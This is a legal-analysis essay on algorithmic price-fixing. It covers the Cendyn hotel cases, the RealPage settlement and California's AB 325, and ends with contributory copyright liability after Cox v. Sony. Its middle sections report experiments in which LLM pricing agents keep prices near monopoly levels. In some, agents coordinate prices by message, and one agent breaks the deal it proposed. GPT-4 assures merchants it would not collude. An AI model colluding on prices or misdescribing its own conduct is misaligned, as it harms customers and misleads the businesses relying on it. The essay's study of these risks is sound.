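When competitors deal with a common partner, lawyers picture a wheel. The partner is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim.

```
   Hotel A ------- Hotel B
      |  \         /  |
      |   Software    |
      |    vendor     |
      |  /         \  |
   Hotel D ------- Hotel C
```

The diagonal lines are the hotels' licences with the vendor. The outer lines are the rim, and without them there are four separate vertical agreements instead of one price-fixing scheme. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a broker helped many borrowers get government-insured loans by fraud. Prosecutors charged everyone with a single conspiracy, but the Supreme Court held that there had been several, because most of the borrowers were connected only through the broker and so formed no rim.

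Each borrower in *Kotteakos* had agreed to a fraud with the broker, and so was still guilty of something even without an agreement among the borrowers. A hotel that licenses pricing software has usually agreed to nothing unlawful by doing so, so the case against it may depend entirely on the rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves.

### The Las Vegas case

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, which supplied their pricing software. They claimed that the hotels had joined a hub-and-spoke conspiracy to charge the prices Cendyn recommended or, alternatively, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn unreasonably restrained trade. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), a Nevada court dismissed both claims in separate orders. The guests appealed both dismissals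 but later abandoned the conspiracy claim.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nevada and other western states, therefore considered only the licences. It regarded them as ordinary sales contracts that left every hotel free to set its own prices. The guests had alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn confidential data about its prices and occupancy, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. The judges noted in a footnote that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such data. The law firm Paul, Weiss points to another footnote, in which the judges acknowledged that the hotels could have agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but the guests had given up that claim.

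The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 20 April 2026. The refusal sets no precedent and does not mean the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit.

### What the Atlantic City guests alleged

The Atlantic City guests sued several casino-hotels and Cendyn over room prices charged since June 2018. Their case concerns Rainmaker, a set of pricing programs that Cendyn acquired in 2019. They said the software continuously received current, non-public prices and occupancy from each hotel's booking systems, and that its algorithm analysed them together with the same kind of data from competing hotels. Several times a day, they said, it produced an "optimal" price for each hotel and loaded it automatically into that hotel's system.

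The hotels could still change the price. But the guests alleged that only selected staff were allowed to, that Cendyn reserved overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it used them. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, a figure they attributed to Cendyn.

The guests relied partly on figures from New Jersey's gambling regulators. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. By 2019 the average daily rate had risen by about $15 at Bally's and $60 at the Tropicana. Hard Rock, which opened only in 2018, did not fit the pattern. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

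These are allegations. On a motion to dismiss, judges must assume that a complaint's factual claims are true and decide whether they would support a case. The Third Circuit expressly made no finding about how Rainmaker works.

### Why the claim survived

A New Jersey district judge dismissed the claim in 2024 because she thought the guests had only implied, and never clearly alleged, that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. Kully and Kadoura (2026), in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, quote her criticism of their "linguistic equivocation". The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, read the same passages as a clear enough allegation of pooling. It thought demanding more detail would be unfair because, before discovery, the guests could not explain how Cendyn's private software worked.

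The hotels also argued that they could not have acted in parallel, because they had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018. They relied on *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), in which the same appeals court had rejected a conspiracy claim against several lenders. Over a period of months, some of those lenders had refused credit to a company that requested it, while others had reduced or even increased its credit.

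The court distinguished *Burtch* because the Atlantic City guests did not allege that the conspiracy began when each hotel signed up. They relied on the hotels' conduct during the claim period, when all of them used Rainmaker and most of their prices rose as occupancy fell. A program can also become a means of collusion years after its first customer buys it, once competitors start supplying their data. This reasoning is persuasive up to a point. A hotel that bought the software in 2004, before its rivals had it, can hardly have bought it to coordinate with them, but it may have had a different reason for keeping it in 2018. The guests will still have to show that something changed, and the staggered adoption dates may count against them then.

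Parallel conduct alone would not have been enough to sustain the claim, so the court considered the plus factors. The alleged motive was financial, because the hotels had heavy debts and weak cash flow for years after the 2008 recession. They also operated in a concentrated market that was hard for new competitors to enter, and guests had few good substitutes.

The court gave more weight to the allegation that the hotels had acted against their own interests. An empty room costs a casino-hotel more than the room rate, because a guest might also have gambled. Gambling brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and rooms about 11%, though by 2019 the shares were 55% and 19%. The judges would have expected a hotel with falling occupancy to cut its prices and fill its casino, and they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for its failure to do so.

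That is too strong, because renting 5% fewer rooms at 25% higher prices increases room revenue by about 19%. Doing so is a bad decision only if the missing guests would have gambled enough to make up the difference, and a hotel might have learned on its own that guests who come for cheap rooms gamble very little. General inflation of about 14% between 2019 and 2022 also explains part of the increase. The rise in room revenue before 2019 may partly reflect the opening of Hard Rock, if the combined figures include it. The guests did not have to rule out these possibilities in their complaint, but the hotels are likely to raise them once there is evidence to argue over.

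The main evidence of a traditional conspiracy was the alleged exchange of data. According to the guests, each hotel knew that the recommendations it received drew on its rivals' confidential information, and that its rivals knew this too. They also alleged that the hotels had opportunities to conspire at industry events, learned of one another's dealings with Cendyn from publications and events, and suddenly stopped pricing rooms independently. A former Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. Cendyn also allegedly led discussions with hotel staff about avoiding price wars.

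Exchanging information with a competitor is not unlawful per se, but it can help to show an agreement, and here it may be the most important evidence. A hotel that keeps its prices high because it expects its rivals to do the same may be making an ordinary prediction. It is harder to explain why the hotel would give the vendor its current prices and occupancy, knowing that the vendor would use them to advise the hotel's rivals.

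The hotels' power to override Rainmaker did not defeat the claim either. Competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they sometimes depart from the agreement. An acceptance rate of 90% made it more plausible that the hotels had agreed to follow the recommendations, although a hotel might also accept most recommendations because they are good.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same pricing formulas in Excel would also be conspirators. The court replied that the guests had alleged much more than the separate use of identical software. It borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested replacing the algorithm with "a guy named Bob". If Bob is not allowed to collect confidential pricing information from every firm in a market and then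 tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

### Whether the two decisions conflict

Courts reached opposite results in the hotel guests' cases, which involved the same vendor's software but differed in several ways. Lawyers disagree about how much the opposite results matter. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible conflict that could interest the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) treats the decisions as largely reconcilable.

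| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The licences with Cendyn together restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn used it to advise other hotels | Alleged to inform every hotel's recommendations |
| Following recommendations | High acceptance rate, no requirement to accept | 90% acceptance, restricted overrides |
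| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

Arnold & Porter has the better argument on the law. The Ninth Circuit never decided what would count as a rim, because the guests had stopped claiming that there was one. The courts also gave different weight to the hotels' freedom to set prices, because each court was deciding a different question. That freedom is a good reason to think that a licence does not restrain a hotel, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the hotels had agreed among themselves.

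The judges differ more in how they read complaints. Kully and Kadoura argue that the Third Circuit kept the usual requirement of pooled confidential data but made it easier to meet, because its general suspicion of pricing algorithms affected how it read the allegations. The court did observe that such algorithms "tend to rely on the collective input of data". Many pricing programs use only a seller's own records and public prices, so this observation should not replace an allegation about the particular product.

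Trial judges had mostly made the same distinction before these appeals. In 2023 a Tennessee judge allowed tenants to sue landlords who used RealPage, a program that recommends rents. In his view, the best evidence of a horizontal agreement was that each landlord supplied confidential data knowing that its competitors would do the same. A Washington judge allowed a similar claim over Yardi's rental software in 2024. In March 2026, however, an Illinois judge dismissed a claim against Amadeus, a travel technology company.

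The Atlantic City case has returned to the district court, where the guests will eventually need evidence to support their allegations. Goerlich and colleagues expected the hotels to ask the Supreme Court to intervene first. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December 2026.

### The RealPage settlement

The Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Because the case settled, the court never decided whether RealPage's ordinary use of landlords' data had been unlawful.

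Under the settlement, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data when its software calculates a rent recommendation. It may still train models on non-public data, but only if the data is at least twelve months old and does not come from active leases. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the models also may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. A landlord should therefore be unable to learn from the software what another landlord across the street is charging this week.

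Other terms address how a recommendation can become a common price. RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing landlords' prices. According to a PolicyRisk summary, landlords must be able to reject recommendations, and each must set its own limits for any automatic acceptance. RealPage must also stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys and stop discussing trends based on non-public data at user meetings. It must accept a monitor and cooperate in the government's case against property managers.

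The settlement binds only its parties. Another vendor may treat it as a guide to what federal officials will tolerate, but following its terms would not guarantee that the vendor could defeat a private claim.

### California's AB 325

California responded with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. An early draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, but Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that legislators dropped that ban. The final version covers algorithms that use competitors' data, whether or not it is public. Claimants under this provision still have to prove an agreement, so it does not make every shared algorithm illegal.

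A second provision goes further by prohibiting anyone from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing another person to adopt its recommended price. Alston & Bird (2025) notes that this requires no agreement and that the statute does not define coercion, although the legislative materials suggest that it includes penalising a firm for refusing a recommendation. If a California vendor ran a system like the one alleged in Atlantic City, its customers might argue that scoring hotels on their overrides was coercive. Their claim against the vendor would not require an agreement among the hotels. However, a score with no consequences would be a weak example of coercion.

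AB 325 also changes what a Cartwright Act complaint must contain. Claimants must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but they need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Some lawyers read federal law as requiring both. The change might have made little difference to the Las Vegas and Atlantic City guests, because the Third Circuit already requires only plausibility and the Las Vegas guests had abandoned the claim it would have helped. It is unsettled whether federal courts will apply California's rule to Cartwright Act claims.

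### Whether using the same model could supply a rim

The parties in the four-party example do not compete with one another, so there is no rim among them. A rim becomes possible if competing users rely on the same model. Suppose five debt-collection agencies use agents built on the fine-tuned model to decide what commission to charge creditors. Each knows that the other four use the model, and it recommends 30% to all of them.

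Neither hotel decision would allow a court to infer an agreement from those facts alone. The Ninth Circuit held that hotels' awareness of one another's use of Cendyn was not enough, and the Third Circuit distinguished the separate use of identical software. The agencies may all have chosen the model because it is cheap and works well, and it is likely to give them similar answers to similar questions.

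The case becomes stronger if following the model makes sense for an agency only when the others follow it too, as with the distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. An agency might accept the 30% recommendation, even though a cheaper rival could take its clients, because it is confident no rival will offer a lower price. But that confidence doesn't amount to a commitment, as the petrol stations show, so a claimant would need further evidence. For example, the fine-tuner might have written to all five agencies, named them as customers and promised that the model would end competition over commissions if everyone followed it. If the agencies then followed the model, a court could treat their conduct as accepting an invitation.

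The agencies could also create a rim, an agreement linking them to one another, by knowingly pooling confidential data. The clearest case would be a tool that sends their current commissions to the model before each recommendation. It is less clear when training a model on their data would count as pooling. A general model trained on millions of documents may contain nothing useful about what five agencies charge today, but one retrained each week on their fee records could work much like a live feed. The RealPage settlement's twelve-month rule addresses that danger, but nobody has established that twelve months is the right limit for every market.

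A firm's knowledge that others use the same model may therefore help support an inference of agreement, but it should not be enough on its own. Otherwise, every firm that adopted a popular model would risk being treated as conspiring with the rest of its industry. Pricing experiments have found that AI agents can raise prices without any agreement, and a conspiracy claim does not cover those increases unless the firms using the agents have agreed with each other.

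### Whether licences amount to agreement on the harm

A conspiracy can link people in a chain rather than around a hub. In *United States v. Bruno* (1939), a federal appeals court treated drug smugglers, middlemen and retailers as members of one conspiracy. The smugglers and retailers did not deal with one another, but each group knew that somebody had to do the other's part. The Supreme Court later reversed the convictions on a different point.

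The four-party example has a similar chain, since the developer expects others to adapt its model and the user knows that somebody must have built it. But everyone in the drug chain knew that the business was illegal, while the developer, fine-tuner, tool provider and user have agreed at most to supply and use software, which is lawful. Their standard licences may even forbid defamation. A court might give such a clause little weight if nobody enforced it, but the lack of one would not prove an agreement to defame.

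Suppliers who know about a customer's crime present a closer case. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing what the goods were for. But in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it held that a jury could infer that a mail-order drug company shared a doctor's illegal purpose from the nature of the drug, the quantities and the way the company promoted the sales. The company had sold the doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than any ordinary practice needed, and had encouraged bulk orders with discounts.

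On the original facts, the case against each of the three suppliers is weaker than the case against the sugar sellers, because none of the suppliers knows about the false accusation. A fine-tuner that knew a few customers would use its model to defame debtors would be in roughly the sugar sellers' position. The tool provider would look more like the drug company if it learned that the user's agent was publishing false accusations, offered a discount for more posts and took a share of the debts recovered. A jury could then infer that the provider and the user had agreed to defame debtors. In a civil claim for conspiracy, the provider could owe the debtor the entire $100,000, including losses from posts it never read.

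## Pricing experiments: AI agents that raise prices without an agreement

Sellers can sometimes keep prices high without the agreement that conspiracy law requires. For example, two petrol stations may keep their prices high if each expects the other to match any cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Since 2020, researchers have found that pricing programs can do the same in simulated markets, although the programs cannot communicate and nobody has told them to collude. Customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it, but they may have nobody to sue if there was no agreement.

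### The Q-learning study

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and updates its estimate of the long-term reward from each. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts with a period of low prices, then gradually raising them again.

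It was unclear how much these results mattered outside the laboratory. Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) also describes a dispute over whether such programs learn to coordinate at all, since a program that stops trying alternatives too soon may account for some of the high prices. Language models avoid the training problem because a firm can use one off the shelf.

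### A market with two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. Two firms sell similar products, which cost $1 each to make. They set their prices at the same time in each of 300 periods, and a formula then determines how many of 100 potential customers buy from each. Firm 1's sales are:

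```
                    e^((2 - p1)/0.25)
100 x  -------------------------------------------
        e^((2 - p1)/0.25) + e^((2 - p2)/0.25) + 1
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two prices, e is about 2.718, and each 2 represents a product's quality. The 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers, and the final 1 accounts for people who buy nothing.

The competitive price in this market is $1.47. At that price neither firm can earn more in a single period by changing its own price, and each earns $22.29. The monopoly price is $1.92, which is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Each firm then earns $33.75.

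Each agent saw its own costs, sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. It did not see the formula, and nobody told it that its competitor was also a computer program. Its main instruction was to maximise profit in the long run.

### Why a seller might not cut its price

The table applies the formula to two sellers, A and B, and rounds their profits per period to the nearest dollar.

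| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.47 | $12 | $37 |

When A and B both charge $1.92, A can increase its profit from $34 to $41 by cutting its price to $1.66. If B never reacted, A would do this every time. But if B responds and both prices fall to $1.47 and stay there, A gains $7 once and loses $12 in every later period. A then does better to hold at $1.92 as long as a dollar of next period's profit is worth more than about 40 cents to it today.

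A seller gains from charging a high price only if the other seller does too. If B stays at $1.47, A earns $12 by charging $1.92 and $22 by matching B. Neither seller needs to have promised anything for both to gain from high prices.

### Small changes in wording

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was important and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged the agent to explore aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below its competitor usually leads to more sales.

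Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level. With the version that mentioned lower prices, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods, and profit was about $28.60 per firm. The profit-focused version led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, and profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the profit-focused instructions also said that undercutting a competitor increases sales, so ignorance of how demand works does not explain the difference.

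A third version added that earlier profits were preferable to later ones. In theory this should make price cuts more attractive, but the average price was again $1.69. A business owner could easily have chosen any of the three without suspecting that the wording would affect competition.

### Evidence that agents avoid price wars

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, according to a measure of semantic similarity. Agents given the profit-focused instructions wrote about 60% of the 221.

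A model's account of its reasoning can be wrong, so Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's notes affected its behaviour. They rewound past runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. When the sentence instead recommended undercutting competitors, prices fell by about the same amount.

The experiment shows that the plans influence prices, but 4 cents is a small part of the gap between $1.47 and the prices the agents charged. The evidence of punishment is also modest. Under the profit-focused instructions, when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its next price by only about 1 cent on average. A response that weak would not deter seller A in the example above, although the average may hide a few harsher reactions. The agents may have been avoiding price wars that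 their competitors were unlikely to start.

### Results with newer models

The effect persisted as models improved. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions, the average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive level, and the average profit was $27.19.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that price increases depended on the agents' goals, the number of agents and the type of competitor. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two agents with long-term goals raised prices 22% above the competitive level, while two that sought only immediate profit did not raise them. With one of each, the increase was 10%. With three long-term agents the increase was 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. An agent competing against a Q-learning program raised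 prices by only 2% to 8%.

Two later studies compare models by the share of the possible gain from monopoly that sellers capture, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models. The other study, by Lee, tested the cheapest model from each of four companies.

| Model | Sellers | Share of possible gain | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
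| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 98% | Lee and Park |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 56% | Lee and Park |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 37% | Lee and Park |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 18% | Lee and Park |
| Five other small open models | 2 | Below 0% | Lee and Park |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 79% | Lee |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 | 72% | Lee |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 24% | Lee |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | Below 0% | Lee |

Five of the six open models that Lee and Park tested therefore failed to reproduce the effect. Prices that are too high can also produce a negative score. In Lee's study, GPT-5 nano charged an average of $2.62 when the monopoly price was $2.05, which drove customers away and hurt both buyers and sellers. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with four sellers in one study than with two in the other, the reverse of what standard theory predicts. The studies gave their agents different histories and instructions, which may matter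 more than the number of competitors.

Lee also tested markets that mixed the models. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the possible gain, whereas a market with one seller of each of the four models captured only 2%. Gemini always opened at $3.00, the highest average opening price of the four, and Claude always opened at $2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped. After that, when a competitor undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. High prices in these markets may result more from inertia than from any threat of retaliation.

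The information an agent receives can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller takes every sale. Agents that saw the full price history of both firms and reset their price every period left customers with 15% of the total gains from trade. Agents that saw summaries of their own results, without competitors' prices, and revised their strategy every 25 or 50 periods left customers with 95%.

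All of these markets are much simpler than real ones. The best field evidence concerns older pricing software. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that, in local markets with two competitors, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

### When agents can send messages

The law is clearer when agents communicate. A LessWrong post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes models that used an optional chat channel to set minimum prices, although their instructions mentioned only profit. In a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, three models running rival vending machines coordinated prices by email. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

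Messages like these would look like evidence of price-fixing if employees had written them. A court would still have to decide whether a firm is bound by an agreement that its agent made without its knowledge, but it would at least have an agreement to consider. By contrast, the agents in the main experiments exchanged only prices.

### Harm without an agreement

In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The law professor Donald Turner gave one practical reason in 1962, arguing that a court could hardly order sellers to ignore one another when they set prices, because no sensible business could obey.

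The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition even when competitors have made no agreement. But in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court set aside the Commission's order against the pricing practices of companies that made lead additives for petrol. The court held that without an agreement there must be at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any independent business reason for the practice. A shop that uses an AI agent because it is cheaper than hiring a pricing manager has an independent business reason.

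Fish and colleagues describe merchants who do not want to overcharge anyone. A cautious merchant might ask a language model whether it would collude before using it. GPT-4 replied that it would not. If several merchants rely on that answer, their customers may pay close to monopoly prices even though everyone acted in good faith.

### Blaming the firm for its algorithm or prompt

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* raises the possibility of treating the choice of an algorithm or prompt as the wrongful act. The argument is strongest against a firm that tests twenty prompts, finds one that stops its competitors from cutting prices, and adopts it for that reason. That firm has acted with the purpose of raising prices, but a purpose is not an agreement, so Congress would probably have to change the law to hold it liable.

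The objection is that most prompts reveal very little about purpose. In both of their main prompts, Fish and colleagues asked for long-run profit, which nearly every business wants. Forbidding collusion in the prompt may not help either. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found no reduction in collusion from such an instruction, whereas outside enforcement did reduce it.

It would also be hard to decide whose choice to blame. Suppose the five debt-collection agencies in the previous section each tell an agent to set the commission that will earn the most over time. The agencies write the prompts, but the developer and fine-tuner shape how the model responds to competitors, and a tool provider may decide whether the model sees competitors' current prices. Bichler and colleagues give good reason to think that the tool provider's choice can matter a great deal. The result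 also depends on which models the other agencies use, which an individual agency doesn't control.

Identifying who led the price increase would not solve the problem. When Lee paired Gemini with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers kept the price high, at an average of $1.85, while the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less and made more money. Penalising the leader would therefore punish the firm that gained less. If the penalty were instead based on profit, it would fall on the firm with the lower price.

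### Prohibiting algorithms by their properties

Lawmakers could instead prohibit pricing algorithms that behave in particular ways, whatever their users intended. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed this kind of ban in *Developing competition law for collusion by autonomous artificial agents* (2018). Such a ban partly answers Turner's objection, because a programmer can remove a rule from software even if a human manager could not forget what a competitor charges.

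It is hard to choose which property of a pricing strategy to ban. A ban on retaliating against price cuts would have had little effect on Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers, which rarely retaliated after the first 30 periods. It could also prevent ordinary price-matching, which often benefits customers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, so a rule against sophisticated strategies would miss some algorithms that do so.

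Hiding competitors' prices from agents looks more promising. In an experiment by Bichler and colleagues, this alone roughly halved the price increase. But in a single run with two differently designed agents, prices stayed well above the competitive level even though one agent could not see the other's prices. That agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system against different competitors and with different information, since a model that passes one test may fail another.

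A regulator could also test the prices themselves. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of algorithmic collusion*, propose a statistical audit of whether an algorithm's prices were close to the most profitable response to market conditions. Seller A would fail this audit by staying at $1.92, because a different price would have earned it $7 more in each period when B also charged $1.92. An agent that was merely bad at setting prices would fail too. Lee and Park warn more generally that audits of market outcomes may not identify which agent is responsible.

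### Leaving the conduct lawful

The case for leaving tacit collusion between agents lawful is that a broad rule could punish ordinary competition, and that in several experiments the collusion weakened or disappeared with more sellers, different models or less information. Antitrust law would still apply to firms that agree through a common vendor, as guests allege in the Atlantic City hotel case, and California's AB 325 would still prohibit coercing a firm to adopt a recommended price.

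The objection is that customers would bear the whole loss. At GPT-5.2's average price, they pay 32 cents more per unit than they would in a competitive market. No firm has much reason to look for the cause, and firms might even prefer agents that nobody examines closely, since ignorance would protect them from any claim based on purpose.

Banning pricing algorithms that have certain properties is easier to justify as a rule for the future than as grounds for punishing past prices. A regulator that found an agent keeping prices high could order the firm to change the agent's model, instructions or inputs without proving that anyone intended the high prices. If the firm kept using the same system after the order, its claim to have acted in good faith would be much weaker.

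## Contributory infringement: Cox v. Sony and Akamai v. Limelight

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court held that a company that offers a service to the public, knowing that some customers will use it to infringe copyright, is not liable for contributory infringement unless it intended that use. The Court largely rejected the argument that a firm that carries on after learning that its product causes harm is harder to excuse than one that never knew. Copyright owners have made this argument for decades against companies whose customers copy music and films, partly because the companies are easier to find than the customers.

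Contributory infringement means liability for another party's infringement of copyright or a patent. It requires a direct infringer, the party that copied the work or used the invention. Copyright owners can usually identify one, because one person can make an illegal copy alone. Patent owners have more trouble doing so when a company performs some steps of a patented method and leaves the rest to its customers, as happened in *Akamai v. Limelight*.

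### From video recorders to file-sharing

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so American judges developed the rules themselves. For about fifty years, lower courts used a test that Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces to a 1971 appeal. Under this test, a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

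In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because viewers used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. Justice Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law, under which selling an ordinary article of commerce is not contributory infringement just because some buyers use it to infringe. The product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later, as many viewers did, was such a use. Some copyright owners, including the main sports leagues, did not object to it, and the Court held that it was fair use even when the owner did object.

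Twenty years later the dispute was over file-sharing. Napster had kept a central index of its users' music files, and it shut down when it could not comply with a court order to block the infringing ones. Grokster and StreamCast then distributed software that needed no central index, so they could not control what people shared. A lower court held that *Sony* protected them because the software had lawful uses.

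The Supreme Court disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). *Sony* prevented courts from presuming unlawful intent from a product's design, but courts could still consider other evidence of intent. Grokster and StreamCast had courted former Napster users and had not tried to filter out infringing files. Their advertising revenue also grew as more people used the software. The Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. It added that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough for liability.

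Neither case involved a supplier that could identify particular customers as infringers and went on serving them.

### What Cox did about 163,000 notices

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices, each identifying a connection allegedly used to share music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-stage policy that began with warnings and ended with closing the account. Over those two years, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills.

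In 2019 a Virginia jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 per work. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the award and the jury's finding of vicarious liability. Vicarious liability is separate from contributory infringement and does not require knowledge of the infringement. It applies to a defendant that has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. The court found no such interest because Cox charged the same monthly fee whatever its customers did.

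The appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement. Jurors had seen evidence that Cox traced repeated infringement to specific accounts, believed it would continue, and kept the accounts open to avoid losing revenue.

All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a copyright owner can prove the necessary intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it was not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Cox had discouraged infringement, however weakly, and its internet service had many lawful uses.

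*Observations on Cox v. Sony* points out that the phrase "tailored to infringement" seems to be new. The word "only" is the more important change. *Sony* and *Grokster* each described a sufficient route to liability, but, as Ochoa notes, neither ruled out other routes. Thomas reasoned that the Court should be reluctant to extend a form of liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act. He also observed that the Patent Act lists the same two routes.

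The decision separates knowledge from purpose, two of the grades of fault described earlier. A provider that is practically certain a customer will infringe has knowledge, but it can lawfully continue the service if it has done nothing to encourage the infringement. Ochoa objects that Thomas treated a continuing service like a product. Sony had no further dealings with the buyer after selling a video recorder, whereas Cox could decide every month whether to keep serving an account. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) calls the decision "a welcome corrective". Its practical appeal is clearest for internet access, since a whole household could lose its connection because of one person's downloads.

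### Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have cleared Cox while leaving other kinds of claim open. She thought copyright owners should also be able to sue for aiding and abetting, which under *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) requires helping with the intention that the wrong succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intention if the defendant went ahead knowing that the result was substantially certain.

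In her view, Cox did not know enough about who was infringing. After three notices about a family home, Cox might be nearly certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it would not know which family member was responsible, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. It knew even less about the individual users of connections it supplied to universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers.

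Sotomayor worried about how the majority's rule would affect the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet companies from copyright claims. To qualify, they must have a reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and companies that host users' material must also remove infringing items when notified. The safe harbour gives a company a reason to act only if it might otherwise be liable. Sotomayor wrote that the majority "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because access providers now face no realistic risk of liability whatever they know or do.

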